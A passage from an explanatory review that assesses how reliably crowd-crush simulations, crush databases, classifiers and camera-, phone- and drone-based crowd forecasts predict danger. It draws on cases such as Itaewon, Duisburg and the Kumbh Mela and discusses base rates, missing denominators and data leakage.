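The simulated crowding appeared at about the same time and place as in the videos. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the walking parameters to the videos, since each run took too long, so the match deserves some credit. But the number of danger zones peaked at about 4:15 p.m. and fell suddenly when the simulation removed the main fence. In Duisburg, removing the fences at about 4:20 p.m. did not prevent the deaths. The estimate of arrivals is also doubtful. It relies on Weidmann's curve and a constant speed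 of 0.7 metres per second, which on that curve corresponds to about 1.75 people per square metre and nearly maximum flow.

The two studies agree that one-way movement would have helped but disagree about the police cordons. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the cordons greatly reduced the number of dangerous spots, while Pretorius and colleagues had found no benefit. Zhao and colleagues say they cannot identify the reason for the disagreement because the studies differ in several ways. Both models had reproduced the same disaster, but a police commander would have reached different conclusions about the cordons depending on which one they used.

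Zhao and colleagues also showed 58 people either the original simulation or the best alternative through a virtual-reality headset. They expected the original to be more stressful, but reported distress did not differ between the groups. Those who watched the safer alternative had more frequent skin responses, a sign of arousal, perhaps because they moved further along the ramp and saw more. The experiment does not support the simulation's estimates of danger.

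### Detecting crush from disorder

Contact forces take a lot of computing, and many programs do not calculate them. Harding, Gwynne and Amos (2011), in *Mutual Information for the Detection of Crush*, proposed a cheaper sign of danger based only on where people are and which way they are heading. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the position *x* and the heading *θ* it is

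*I*(*X*, *Θ*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *θ*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *θ*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*θ*))]

where *p* is the share of people with a given position, heading or combination of the two. Harding and colleagues calculate it for both directions on the floor plan and take the average.

Suppose half the people in a hall stand on the left and walk left, and the other half stand on the right and walk right. A person's side of the hall then fully predicts their direction, and the mutual information between the two is one bit. If people head in random directions, it is zero. The idea is that an orderly crowd has a high value, which drops when people start pushing and changing course.

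The formula also gives zero if everyone in the hall walks to the right, because a person's position then adds nothing to what is known about their heading. A calm one-way corridor could therefore be mistaken for a crush.

Harding and colleagues tested the method on the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, which killed 100 people. They simulated 450 people with FDS+Evac and kept its default settings for bodies and forces instead of tuning them to the fire. But they used the official investigation to decide how people would leave. It found that only 12 people used the kitchen door, so exactly 12 simulated people knew about it. The stage door closed after 30 seconds, as it had in the fire.

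Across 64 runs, the average simulated force first peaked after about 65 seconds. During the real disaster, a television crew's camera turned away from the main door at 71 seconds, and when it turned back at 102 seconds, people were piled up there. The timing matches well, although the 31-second gap in the film makes a match easier. Over the whole evacuation, mutual information was low when force was high, and it fell close to zero while people were jammed at the exits.

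The method tracked a simulated force, so the test shows that one output of FDS+Evac correlates with another. Harding and colleagues checked their evacuation times against simulations by NIST, not against a record of when each person got out. They had called the method an early warning in *An early warning method for crush* (2010), but a correlation between disorder and force does not show that disorder comes first. The disorder value also covers the whole building, so it does not show where a crush might occur.

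They also tested for false alarms in an invented room with one entrance, one exit and an obstacle. In the normal case 10 people entered per second, and in the emergency 30 entered per second and wanted to walk faster. Mutual information was clearly lower in the emergency, and they concluded that false alarms were unlikely. But an alarm has to distinguish a crush from a very dense crowd that is safe, such as the one in Pamplona every July, and the test didn't include such a crowd.

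### Why a good fit to a past disaster is weak evidence

The queue in front of a passage, described earlier, shows how different settings can fit the same event. The waiting area went from 600 people to 3,000 in 30 minutes, so arrivals exceeded exits by 80 people a minute. This could have happened with 400 people arriving each minute and 320 getting through, or with 200 arriving and 120 getting through. Either pair of rates reproduces the density on the day exactly, minute by minute.

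Suppose the organisers widen the passage for next year so that it carries a quarter more people. In the first version, 400 people a minute can get through and no queue forms. In the second, 150 of the 200 people who arrive each minute get through, and the area still becomes just as full, after 48 minutes. The organisers can use a past disaster to decide which forecast to believe only if somebody counted the people at the passage, and nobody did in Itaewon.

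Knowing the outcome also affects what goes into a model. *CrowdLogo* (2023) simulates the 2017 crush in Turin's Piazza San Carlo, where firecrackers set off a rush that fatally injured three people and hurt more than a thousand. The paper reports that investigators found iron barriers at the entrances had trapped people on their way out and broken beer bottles had made them slip. A modeller who starts after the inquiry knows that barriers and glass matter, but one who started a month before the event would have had a long list of possible hazards and no reason to pick those two.

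*Simulation of counter flow pedestrian dynamics in hallways using spheropolygons* (2013) recreates a fatal Halloween party at the Madrid Arena. Police estimated that 7,700 people were on the ground floor, which measured 55 by 35 metres, an average of four per square metre. The organisers had permission to sell 9,000 tickets, but a judge found that 19,000 had been issued. A simulation run before the party using the permitted number would have started with a different crowd size.

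The most serious gap is the lack of comparison with crowded days that ended safely. Liang and colleagues compared the phone data for the night with the average for October 2022, which shows that Halloween was not an ordinary evening but not that it differed from earlier Halloweens without deaths. Officials said that the crowd of about 100,000 was not much larger than in previous years, according to Daum's *Itaewon, a party district with international vibe, was magnet for Halloween revelers*. They had an interest in saying so, since critics were asking why they had not prepared. But Jang, in *Last Year's Halloween Was Crowded Too*, reports that the local police station handled 353 emergency calls over the Halloween weekend of 2019 and 368 in 2021, when the weekend total was 2.4 times the usual number for that month. If a model also predicts a fatal density for those weekends, its success with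 2022 is little evidence that it can forecast a crush.

Reproducing a known disaster is weak evidence that a model is good, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a good model reproduces the disaster 95 times out of 100, and a poor model with enough adjustable inputs does so 90 times out of 100. If a model is equally likely to be good or poor beforehand, reproducing the disaster raises the chance that it is good from 50 to only 51 per cent. Suppose also that the good model correctly predicts no crush on a set of comparable safe days 80 times out of 100, and the poor one only 20 times. Passing that test as well would raise the chance to about 81 per cent.

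*Crowd simulation incorporating a route choice model and similarity evaluation* (2023) compares a simulation with the recorded movement of a crowd after a fireworks display at Moji Port in Japan, where tens of thousands of people walk to the nearest station. Guards direct people at two junctions and can hold them back at seven other points. Data from ordinary events like this one can be used to test whether a model meant to detect danger raises false alarms.

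### Fixed settings, other disasters and safe days

A stronger test would be to calibrate a model on one disaster, then run it with the same settings on other disasters and on comparable days when nobody was hurt. The modeller would set the alarm threshold beforehand and supply only the site plan and arrivals for each new event. The model would pass if it flagged the disasters and raised no alarm on most of the safe days.

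Nobody appears to have published such a test for a crowd-crush simulation. Hwang and Kim come closest because they also simulated two other real incidents with their techniques. However, they present these simulations as a demonstration that the methods can handle other kinds of extreme crowd behaviour, not as predictions made with fixed settings, and they did not include safe days. Different teams have applied buildingEXODUS to the Station fire, the Love Parade and the Paris office drill, but each team made its own assumptions, so the three results do not test one fixed model.

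Itaewon would be a practical place to start, because Liang and colleagues have publicly archived their field data and simulation code, and Seoul's phone estimates also cover the ordinary Saturdays of that October. Researchers would first have to replace the simulation's arrival rule, because it fills the alley regardless of the date.

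## Statistical models built on records of past crushes

Instead of simulating how people walk, a planner can judge an event from records of past crushes, much as an insurer prices a policy from past claims. But an insurer also knows how many customers made no claim. Collections of crowd crushes list only the events that went wrong, so they omit safe days, as do the simulations of Itaewon.

### What the collections contain

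Most worldwide collections of crowd-crush records come from news reports. Claudio Feliciani's team at the University of Tokyo compiled 281 accidents, according to Martin's *Travelling overseas?* (2023). The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) gives counts for two overlapping periods in its hazard profile *Stampede or Crushing (Human)*. *Characteristics of crowd disaster* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses searches of the news database Factiva in English and Chinese. India also has an official count, because its police forces report "stampede" cases to the National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB). *Data*, an article on the Indian data-journalism site Factly, totals these cases.

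| Collection | Period | Entries | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feliciani's team, first version | 1900–2019 | 281 | At least one death or ten people injured |
| UNDRR | 1980–2007 | 215 | No threshold given |
| UNDRR | 1980–2012 | 350 | No threshold given |
| Yang and colleagues | 1989–2021 | 293 | Any death or injury caused by high density, if a well-known publisher reported it |
| NCRB, India only | 1996–2022 | about 3,935 | Cases recorded by police |

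India alone has 14 times as many entries in 27 years as Feliciani's team found worldwide in 120, so the two collections can't cover the same kinds of event. The collections also differ in which causes of harm they include. Feliciani and colleagues exclude deaths from fire, smoke and weapons. Yang and colleagues require that density caused the harm, but one of their groups consists largely of nightclub fires, and they acknowledge that many of those victims died from the fire. Working With Crowds, an online collection that other researchers draw on, lists the Chorbagan crush of October 2026 next to a fatal shooting outside a school stadium and a pickup truck that drove onto a football pitch. Training a model on that list without sorting it would mix several different dangers.

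Inclusion rules also change between versions. The newest edition of the Tokyo list, *List of crowd accidents from 1900 to 2024*, adds 132 accidents but keeps only accidents with at least one death, so adding 132 to the earlier 281 would give the wrong total.

### What the news leaves out

In *How to Navigate Crowd Crushes History?*, Dubroca-Voisin (2023) merged six existing lists of crowd crushes. The most complete list covered 59 per cent of the merged total and the least complete 14 per cent, and each list contained crushes that none of the others had. The merged list must also be incomplete, since all six probably miss some of the same events. Older and smaller crushes are the most likely to be missing.

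The languages searched also affect which crushes are counted. Of the 246 disasters that Yang and colleagues found through Factiva, 47 appeared only in Chinese sources. Searches in Hindi, Arabic or Portuguese would presumably find more. Their English search also required the word "tragedy" or "disaster" in the article, which favours crushes with many victims.

Death tolls are uncertain even for famous events. Officials said about 30 people died in the crush at the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage, on 29 January 2025. BBC News Hindi found at least 82 deaths in four separate crushes there, according to Suryavanshi's *From Maha Kumbh To Karur* (2025).

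All of this makes trends hard to identify. Martin reports about three serious accidents a year in the 1990s and nearly 12 a year in the 2010s, and notes that the internet and social media may account for part of the rise. World population grew by less than a third in that time, yet Dubroca-Voisin finds that the number of crushes per head is not steadily increasing. That finding is easier to believe if much of the apparent rise comes from better reporting. The UNDRR figures imply an even sharper jump, from fewer than eight events a year before 2008 to 27 a year from 2008 to 2012 (135 events in total). A wider search is a more likely explanation than a sudden change in crowds. UNDRR also cites a 2009 paper for the later death toll, but that paper cannot have covered 2012.

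The type of event has also changed. Nearly all the accidents that Feliciani's team found for the 1970s happened at sporting events, but religious gatherings have since overtaken them. The researchers attribute the shift to safety rules such as Britain's Green Guide, first published in 1973. That is plausible for British football, but the shift may also reflect gaps in the records, because football grounds in the 1970s had reporters and many rural temples did not.

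Indian records show how much a count can depend on who records it. Factly gives 1,532 cases for 2009 and five for 2018, and safer crowds alone cannot explain a drop that large. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) gives 424 cases for 2015 and 25 for 2024. Deaths fell from 480 to 147 between those years, so deaths per case rose from about one to about six. Police probably changed what they recorded as a case.

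Deaths are a steadier measure, but single disasters dominate the totals. *Ten States Account for 84% of India's Stampede Deaths* (Matta, 2026) reports 32 deaths in 2023 and 147 in 2024. A crush at a religious gathering in Hathras in July 2024 killed at least 121 people. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 26, within the range of 14 to 32 a year that The Wire (2025) lists for 2020 to 2023. The annual total therefore depends mostly on whether one very bad event happened that year, so one year's total is a poor guide to the next.

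### The missing denominator

The probability of a crush at a certain type of event is the number of crushes at such events divided by the total number of such events. The collections of past crushes include the first number, with errors, but don't record how many events took place.

Yang and colleagues coded 293 crowd disasters by occasion, type of place, location of the crush, trigger, waiting time and number of casualties. An algorithm then sorted similar disasters into nine groups. One typical pattern is a rush to the exits of a stadium after something dangerous happens. The largest group has 59 disasters, most of which involved people hurrying into a building to get something in short supply, such as discounted goods.

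The two coders each recoded 15 of the other's incidents and agreed on 80 to 100 per cent of the entries, depending on the characteristic. The abstract claims that organisers can use the groups to "link combination of characteristics with likelihood of crowd disaster", but the data set contains only disasters, so it cannot give a likelihood. An organiser whose event resembles one of the groups can usefully learn which kind of crush to prepare for, but not whether the event's chance of a crush is one in a hundred or one in a million.

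The same gap affects comparisons between types of event. According to Martin, almost 70 per cent of the Indian accidents between 2000 and 2019 were related to religious events. If 70 per cent of India's comparable gatherings were also religious, religious gatherings would be no more likely than secular ones to end in an accident. If the share were 35 per cent, they would be more than four times as likely. Nobody seems to know the real share. Matta's finding that ten states account for 84 per cent of India's "stampede" deaths has the same weakness, because many of those states regularly host large pilgrimages. Telangana holds a tribal festival every two years that attracts around ten million people, yet Factly found no "stampede" deaths in the state's official record from its founding in 2014 to 2022.

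Ignoring the denominator can even reverse safety advice. Simulations and laboratory experiments favour one-way movement, but two figures from past crushes could be misread as showing that two-way movement is safer. UNDRR cites a finding that crushes in one-way crowds had a fatality rate 3.46 times that of other crushes, and Yang and colleagues found two-way movement in only 13 per cent of the disasters where the physical space played a part. The first figure only compares crushes with each other, so it measures how deadly a crush is once it has started. The second would have to be compared with the share of all crowded passages that carry two-way traffic.

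Researchers could identify dangerous features without counting every event in the world. Epidemiologists study rare diseases by comparing patients with similar healthy people. A crowd researcher could likewise compare each crush with, say, five safe events of the same kind and size, and estimate how much a shared entrance and exit raises the odds of a crush. This would give an absolute probability only if researchers also knew how common crushes are. It would require detailed records of events at which nothing happened, and journalists rarely write about those. Near misses are hard to find too. Milad Haghani, a co-author of the Tokyo database, told Martin that crowd professionals see them regularly but that they may get no publicity.

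### Classifiers without crushes

A model that classifies events as dangerous or safe needs examples of both, but examples of dangerous events are scarce. Most published "stampede prediction" systems avoid this problem by classifying something other than events.

*Stampede Event Prediction Model Based on Sociology and Intelligent Algorithms*, which Jiayi Chang wrote at a Beijing high school, proposes a neural network that combines images with variables such as group dynamics, activity schedules and panic levels. Chang tested it on two public data sets. One is video of campus-style walkways, where the unusual events are cyclists, skaters, small carts and people walking on the grass. The other is a set of photographs of very dense crowds, mostly from Flickr. Neither contains labelled crushes, and the test measured only the average error in the estimated number of people. The network's counts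 were about as accurate as those of some other networks, and the version with all the variables did slightly better than those with only one. Chang does not explain where the panic levels for these pictures came from, or which pictures the network had already seen in training.

Chang also summarises several earlier systems, and the table follows that summary.

| System | Data | Reported result | Problem for forecasting |
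|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, a standard classifier | Motion, heartbeat, noise, humidity and temperature sensors at religious places, stations and a campus | Highest accuracy among the methods compared | Starts from a crowd that is already there |
| Decision tree | Location and movement data from smartphones | Better accuracy and error rate than a baseline | Starts from a crowd that is already there |
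| StampSys | 6,000 labelled images from several cameras | Recognises a "stampede", violence and density | The "stampede" is already in the picture |

Probably no one was crushed while the sensors were running at those stations, so the "stampede" labels likely came from staged movements or from limits the researchers chose. If so, high accuracy means the classifier has learned the researchers' own rule.

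Training on simulated crushes instead of real ones has a similar drawback. Chang describes a cellular automaton by Huo and colleagues in which people can fall and be trampled, but only near exits. A classifier trained on its output would learn that exits are dangerous, and would score well on further simulations because they share that assumption. It could miss a crush like the one at the Jamarat Bridge in 2006, which began on practically open ground.

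None of these systems uses the information a planner has months ahead, such as expected attendance, exit widths and the event's history. No published model seems to have estimated the chance of a crush from such information and been tested on real events that included both crushes and safe days.

### Why rare events defeat good classifiers

Even an apparently excellent classifier would struggle with events this rare. In an invented example, 10,000 events take place and one of them ends in a crush. A model has a recall of 90 per cent and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe events. It therefore raises about 500 false alarms, and a flagged event has a 0.18 per cent chance of a crush:

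0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 500) ≈ 0.0018

A flagged event has a 0.18 per cent chance of a crush, 18 times the base rate of 0.01 per cent, so the flag is informative. Even that small chance can justify a simple precaution. But more than 99.8 per cent of flags are false alarms, and stewards may stop paying attention after a few dozen of them.

| Safe events wrongly flagged | False alarms | Chance of a crush at a flagged event |
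|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.18% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |

The example also shows why accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is a misleading score here. The model is correct about 95 per cent of the time, but calling every event safe without assessing any of them would be correct 99.99 per cent of the time.

The model's flags would be more reliable if it were applied only to events that already look risky. If one in 100 of those events ended in a crush, and the model kept the same recall and false alarm rate, a flagged event would have a 15 per cent chance of a crush. The model might perform worse on this group, though, because the safe events in it resemble the dangerous ones.

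Testing the model is as hard as building it. If it flagged nine of the ten crushes in a test set, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true recall would run from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. At the hypothetical base rate of one crush per 10,000 events, finding ten crushes would take records of about 100,000 events.

Showing that a type of event is safe also takes many events. If the chance of a crush at each event is *p*, the chance that *n* events all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1 in 10,000, this falls below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 30,000, so an authority needs that many crush-free events to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The opening ceremony in Pamplona has gone more than a century without a recorded serious injury, but 100 safe years rule out only a yearly risk above about 3 per cent. This assumes the crowd and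 the square have stayed much the same.

### What medical forecasts show

Injuries and illnesses are far more common than crushes at events, so researchers can test forecasts of medical demand properly. Organisers use these forecasts to decide how many first-aiders and ambulances to send. The usual measures are the number of patients treated on site and the number taken to hospital, each per 1,000 or 10,000 attendees.

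*Prediction modelling studies for medical usage rates in mass gatherings* (Van Remoortel, Scheers and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 16 studies covering more than 1,700 gatherings with over 48 million people. Thirteen studies developed a model, and only three applied an existing model to new events, with poor results. The models overestimated the number of patients at a show in Adelaide, Australia, by up to 22 per cent, and underestimated patients and hospital transfers at a car race and dance music festivals in the United States by 67 to 81 per cent. No study had validated a model on a large set of events that were not used to build it, and the reviewers judged all 16 to be at high risk of bias. None of the models included crowd behaviour.

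Several of the same researchers then built a better-tested model from Belgian Red Cross records. The organisation sends volunteers to more than 8,000 events a year and registers patients even at uneventful ones, so the records can be used to calculate rates. *Predicting medical usage rate at mass gathering events in Belgium* (Scheers, Van Remoortel and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 194 editions of 28 recurring events, attended by about 22 million people. First-aiders treated 131,181 patients, or 59 per 10,000 people, and ambulances took 2,748 to hospital.

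The model is a regression tree. It splits the events in two by the feature that best separates high patient rates from low ones, then keeps splitting the resulting groups until further splits no longer improve predictions for events held back from the calculation. The final tree for patients had eight groups, and the type of event mattered most. City festivals, for instance, formed one group with a predicted rate of 12 per 10,000. For outdoor events in summer, the researchers then adjusted the predicted rate for temperature.

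Scheers and colleagues measured success with *R*², here the square of the correlation between predicted and observed rates. A value of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Test | *R*², patients treated | *R*², hospital transfers |
|---|---|---|
| The 194 editions used to build the model | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| The 2018 editions of 19 of the same events | 0.61 | 0.16 |
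| 69 other gatherings | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The model predicts the number of patients fairly well for next year's edition of an event it already covers, but is practically useless for other events. It grouped events into six broad types, and events of the same type could differ greatly. The sports events used to build it were mostly recreational, such as cycling tours, so it badly underestimated injuries at a triathlon and an obstacle race. Adjusting for temperature improved the fit to the original data but made the predictions for 2018 slightly worse, lowering *R*² from 0.64 to 0.61. Even these predictions had an advantage over real forecasts, because the researchers used the attendance and temperatures recorded at the time.

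Local arrangements also affected the outcome. At the folk festival in Dranouter, the patient rate exceeded 500 per 10,000 in the two years with two first-aid posts and fell below 350 when there was only one. At an indoor dance event, staff sent patients to hospital early because their treatment area was small. Crush databases have a similar problem because the number of recorded crushes depends on who was there to report them.

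The Belgian model learned from more than 130,000 patients and still failed on unfamiliar events. A model of crushes would have a few hundred cases, from many countries and several decades, and would have to predict a much rarer outcome. Predicting later editions of the same event is an easier test, but hardly any event has had enough crushes even for that. The Kumbh Mela comes closest, with six in about 70 years according to Working With Crowds, but the pilgrims, the sites and the policing have changed a great deal in that time.

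## Forecasts of crowd numbers tested on unseen data

Crushes are too rare to train a model on, but phones, ticket systems and cameras record ordinary crowds in stations, squares and stadiums every day. Researchers can use these records to train a model to forecast how many people will be in a place, then test it on days left out of the training data. Such a forecast would give planners an estimate of arrivals, the input that the queue calculations described earlier depend on most.

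### How a crowd forecast works

The developer picks a target, such as the number of people in a zone, and a horizon, which is how far ahead to predict. The developer then arranges past records in a table, where each row pairs the information available at one moment with the target's value one horizon later. The algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the target from that information with the smallest error over all rows.

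The input data limit how far ahead a model can forecast. Cameras show only people who have already arrived. Map searches can precede a crowd by an hour or more, ticket bookings come days or weeks ahead, and a calendar of events may be complete a year in advance.

Boosted trees are a common algorithm for this task. A decision tree sorts past cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 5,000 phones were in the area an hour earlier or whether the day was a holiday. It predicts the average crowd size in the cases with the same answers. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, can take in a whole series of hours at once. Both methods learn what usually followed similar situations, so they tend to forecast an ordinary Friday well but do badly on a night unlike any in the records.

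### The Baidu study of the Shanghai Bund

On New Year's Eve 2014, a crush killed 36 people and injured 49 on the Bund, Shanghai's riverfront. Researchers at Baidu, which runs China's largest map app, then looked for signs of the crowd in the app's data, since people often look up a route before they set off. Zhou, Pei and Wu (2016), in *Early Warning of Human Crowds Based on Query Data from Baidu Map*, found that on about 80 per cent of days in 2014, searches for the Bund peaked at least an hour before the number of phones there did. On more than half of the days, the gap was at least two hours.

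Their first method is an alarm that sounds when hourly searches for a place exceed a threshold set well above the usual daily peak. They tested it at six places in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen, counting an alarm as correct if the number of phones there became abnormally high within the next three hours. On the night of the crush, it would have sounded one to three hours ahead. It would also have sounded before a football match between Real Madrid and AC Milan and before several pop concerts. The alarm therefore detects unusually large crowds, most of which disperse safely.

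The second method uses boosted trees to forecast the number of phones one hour ahead. Its 47 inputs include the number of phones in each of the past four hours and at the same hour on each of the past seven days, recent searches, and whether the day is a holiday. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model for each place on the 60 days before an event there. They tested it on later data, which is the right split because it matches how the model would be used in practice.

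They report that the predictions were very close to the real numbers at all six events, which is surprising for the Bund. The number of phones there on the night was about nine times the peak on other days that week. Boosted trees build predictions from averages of past values, so they can hardly predict a number far above everything in their training data. If the training data stopped before that night, the forecast should have levelled off well below the real crowd, and the paper does not explain why it didn't.

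### Five minutes ahead, from cameras

Newer systems have changed the inputs more than the learning method. They count people directly with cameras and drones, whereas Baidu had to infer crowds from the users of one app. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (Roy Choudhury, Karmakar and Mitra, 2026) still forecasts with boosted trees. A neural network finds people in the images, software calculates the density in each zone, and the trees predict congestion there five minutes ahead. The trees use the zone's density and walking speed, the density in neighbouring zones, the time of day and the stage of the programme. The model learned from density records of 12 earlier events, and its average error on "held-out event data" was 8.3 per cent.

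The paper presents its data as real and describes deployments at the Kumbh Mela and at a victory parade for the cricket team Royal Challengers Bengaluru, but there are reasons for caution. It does not name the 12 events. It reports that at the Kumbh Mela, the system detected a dangerous surge on the main bathing day, Mauni Amavasya, 11 minutes before the crowd would have become unmanageable, and that guards rerouted people in time. The paper gives no year, but the detection software it uses came out in 2023, and the site has hosted only one Kumbh Mela since, in 2025. The crush described earlier happened on Mauni Amavasya that year. The cricket team's celebrations in June 2025 also ended in a crush, which killed 11 people. The paper mentions neither crush.

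Some of its figures are also inconsistent. The time saved in moving guards is 34 per cent in the abstract and 69 per cent in the results. The paper describes the 74 reports from the parade as 41 medical complaints and 33 missing people in one place, and as 74 medical incidents in another.

Even if the 8.3 per cent is accurate, it is unclear what it measures. The cameras' density estimates were off by 3.2 people per square metre on average, on a range from 0.5 to 9.8, so a zone that really holds four could easily be measured as one or seven. At a density of four, an error of 8.3 per cent is only 0.33 people per square metre, about a tenth of the measurement error. A forecast can hardly be that much more accurate than the measurements it learns from, so Roy Choudhury and colleagues probably scored it against the system's own later readings. In that case, the figure shows how well the model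 predicts those readings, whether or not they are right.

They also give no comparison with the simplest forecast, that nothing will change, which is hard to beat over five minutes. In the invented queue described earlier, density rises by 0.13 people per square metre each minute. Starting from four people per square metre, a no-change forecast is about 14 per cent too low after five minutes. In zones where the crowd is steady, it is almost perfect. Averaged over a whole site and a whole day, its error might well be below 8.3 per cent.

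The system has a second alarm, which sounds when a zone's density is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its average over the past 30 minutes. This alarm can stop while a crowd is still growing. If the waiting area in the invented queue is steady at one person per square metre before the surplus begins, the alarm sounds as the density starts to climb. It stops after about 13 minutes, at 2.7 people per square metre, because the past 30 minutes now include the climb, and it stays off as the density rises to five. The system also sends an alert when the five-minute forecast passes a fixed limit, so a warning during that rise would depend on the forecast.

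### Four seconds ahead, from drones

*Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (AllGhayth, AlOtaibi and AlSubaie, 2026) describes a system meant to detect a dangerous crowd before it becomes dense. One network estimates how many people are in each part of a drone picture, and another estimates how they are moving. The system combines these estimates to determine whether more people are entering an area than leaving it, and raises an alarm if the surplus lasts. The queue rule works on the same principle.

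The test used six clips of about a minute each, two of which contained episodes labelled as dangerous. In one of these, the alarm flagged every dangerous frame, on average 4.4 seconds before the danger began. Its precision was 0.23, so roughly three out of four alarm frames were false. In the other clip, it never sounded. With one danger caught out of two, the 95 per cent confidence interval for recall runs from about 1 to 99 per cent, so the test gives almost no information about what share of dangers the alarm would catch. The labels also do not correspond to a known density, because the images have no scale from which to calculate people per square metre.

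AllGhayth and colleagues recommend using the alarm only to direct an operator's attention until they have more data. That is sensible, but two episodes are too few to support their claim that it "ranks congestion onset reliably". Even a perfect alarm with this lead time would come too late to help a packed crowd.

### Why counting fails in the densest scenes

Every camera-based forecast starts from a count, and counts get less accurate as crowds get denser. In *CrowdCue*, Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues (2026) trained a model to count people from both pictures and text, and tested it on 1,332 pictures from four standard collections. The last column of the table divides the average error by the midpoint of each range, which is only a rough guide because the pictures are not spread evenly.

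| People in the picture | Pictures | Average error (people) | Error relative to the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 171 | 9 | 36% |
| 50–200 | 498 | 16 | 13% |
| 200–500 | 378 | 53 | 15% |
| 500–1,000 | 160 | 144 | 19% |
| Over 1,000 | 125 | 449 | – |

As crowds get larger, the error in the number of people grows steeply and the percentage error grows more slowly. The direction of the error matters more than its size for a safety forecast, and above 1,000 people the model systematically undercounts. This is partly because it shrinks each picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, which leaves about 13 pixels per person in a crowd of 20,000, and partly because people in a dense crowd hide each other.

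The drone study found the same bias. Before AllGhayth and colleagues adapted their counting network to the new footage, it missed 195 people on average in frames with more than 291 people. Afterwards it still missed 98, about a third of a crowd of 300. The average error and the average undercount are practically equal in these frames, so the network undercounted nearly all of them. If a camera system misses a third of the people, it shows a crowd of six per square metre as four, which is the usual British planning limit, when the real crowd is close to a crush.

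They had hoped to correct such errors with the conservation law behind continuum models, under which the change in an area's count equals the flow across its edge. The law did not help. They explain that if a network misses the same third of the crowd in both frames, it also misses a third of the flow, so the change in the count still equals the flow.

Specialist counting networks are generally more accurate than the picture-and-text model, but they can mistake a textured background for heads. In tests by Farazi and colleagues, the specialist network STEERER had an average error of 44 people, against 82 for their basic model. Another, P2PNet, counted 2,334 people in a picture with nobody in it. At an event, such an error could cause a false alarm in an empty part of the site.

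Accuracy also falls when the pictures come from a collection that the model has not seen. When the researchers left one of the four collections out of the training, the basic model's error on it rose from 103 to 134 people. Part of the rise may be because this removed more than half of the training pictures. An organiser who installs cameras at a new site would also be using the model on pictures from a source it has not seen.

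### When the test data are not really unseen

A test on unseen data is reliable only if the test data are properly separated from the training data. Suppose a researcher has minute-by-minute densities from 12 events, trains a model on a random 80 per cent of the minutes and tests it on the rest. The crowd at 8:06 p.m. is almost the same as at 8:05 and 8:07, which are probably in the training data. The model can score well by memorising that this zone at this event was crowded around eight, which doesn't help it forecast a thirteenth event. Researchers call this data leakage. The *Drishti* paper's phrase "held-out event data" could mean whole events excluded from training or minutes from events that were included. If it means minutes, the error at a new festival could be much larger than the reported error. The Belgian medical model, for example, worked for familiar events but not for new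 ones.

To avoid leakage, a researcher can hold out whole events, train only on earlier events, and set every threshold before looking at the test events. Holding out places instead tests how well a model estimates crowd numbers at locations whose counts it hasn't seen. *PedNStream* (Mai, Duives and Hoogendoorn, 2026) simulates a city centre as a network of connected streets, where queues can spill back from one street into the next. The researchers used 92 pedestrian-counting sensors in Melbourne. They fed the simulation the counts from 5, 10 or 20 sensors and compared its output with the counts from all the others, in 15-minute steps over 24 hours in May 2025. They repeated this seven times with different sensors. For comparison, they estimated each missing count from the nearest sensors.

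| Sensors supplied | Estimated total ÷ counted total, simulation | Same, nearest sensors | Intervals that match well, simulation | Same, nearest sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.23 | 5.06 | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 2.33 | 5.92 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 3.75 | 5.24 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The simulation beat the nearest-sensor estimate every time, but few intervals matched well, even under a lenient criterion from traffic engineering that accepts a simulated count of 60 as a good match for a real count of 100. The simulation also got worse with more data, and with 20 sensors it produced nearly four times the true number of people. The researchers treat each sensor's count as people entering the network, so someone who walks past several sensors probably enters the simulation several times.

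Mai and colleagues rightly call this a partial validation rather than a strict predictive test. The simulation used sensor counts from the same 24 hours it had to reproduce, so it was estimating current crowd numbers in places without sensors. A city could use it to find crowded streets that have no sensor, but to forecast crowds at a festival, the city would first have to forecast the sensor counts.

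### Two graduation ceremonies

A simulation of people leaving a university graduation comes closer to the test that planners need, because the same event happens every year. About 12,300 students and guests attended each ceremony in a football stadium. In *Model Capacity Frontier*, Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026) filmed the crowd for 25 minutes after the 2025 and 2026 ceremonies and estimated people's positions every ten seconds. They scored each simulation by the larger of its errors for the two years, so a model could not do well by fitting only one year.

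In the first version, everyone got up after a random delay and walked to the nearest exit, as in many evacuation models. The researchers tried 512 settings, and even the best was off by 274 people on average in the part of the stadium they compared. The simulated crowd there typically halved within 7.8 minutes of its peak, while the real crowds took 11.3 and 11.8 minutes. In the second version, a language model chose where the simulated people went. Their directions of movement became more realistic, but the number of people in the area was less accurate than in the first version in 15 of 16 comparisons with the same settings.

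The researchers found the reason in the replays. The first version had unrealistic jams at the nearest exits, and it left out the families who stayed to meet and take photographs on the running track. These errors partly cancelled out, because the jams also kept people in the area for longer. The second version sent people to more exits, which removed the jams, so the missing behaviour was no longer offset. A third version let groups meet and linger, and its numbers were better than the second's in all 16 comparisons.

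If the university had used the first version to test wider exits, the simulation would have shown no jams and the area emptying far too early. A reasonable fit to one year's head count would not have revealed this problem.

Zhao and colleagues used both ceremonies to decide what to change, so neither is unseen data. They write that "a held-out event remains the decisive test", and plan to run the final version on the 2027 ceremony. If they finalize the prediction before that ceremony, it will be a blind prediction of a real crowd of known size, which is very rare in this field.

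### Forecasts made days ahead

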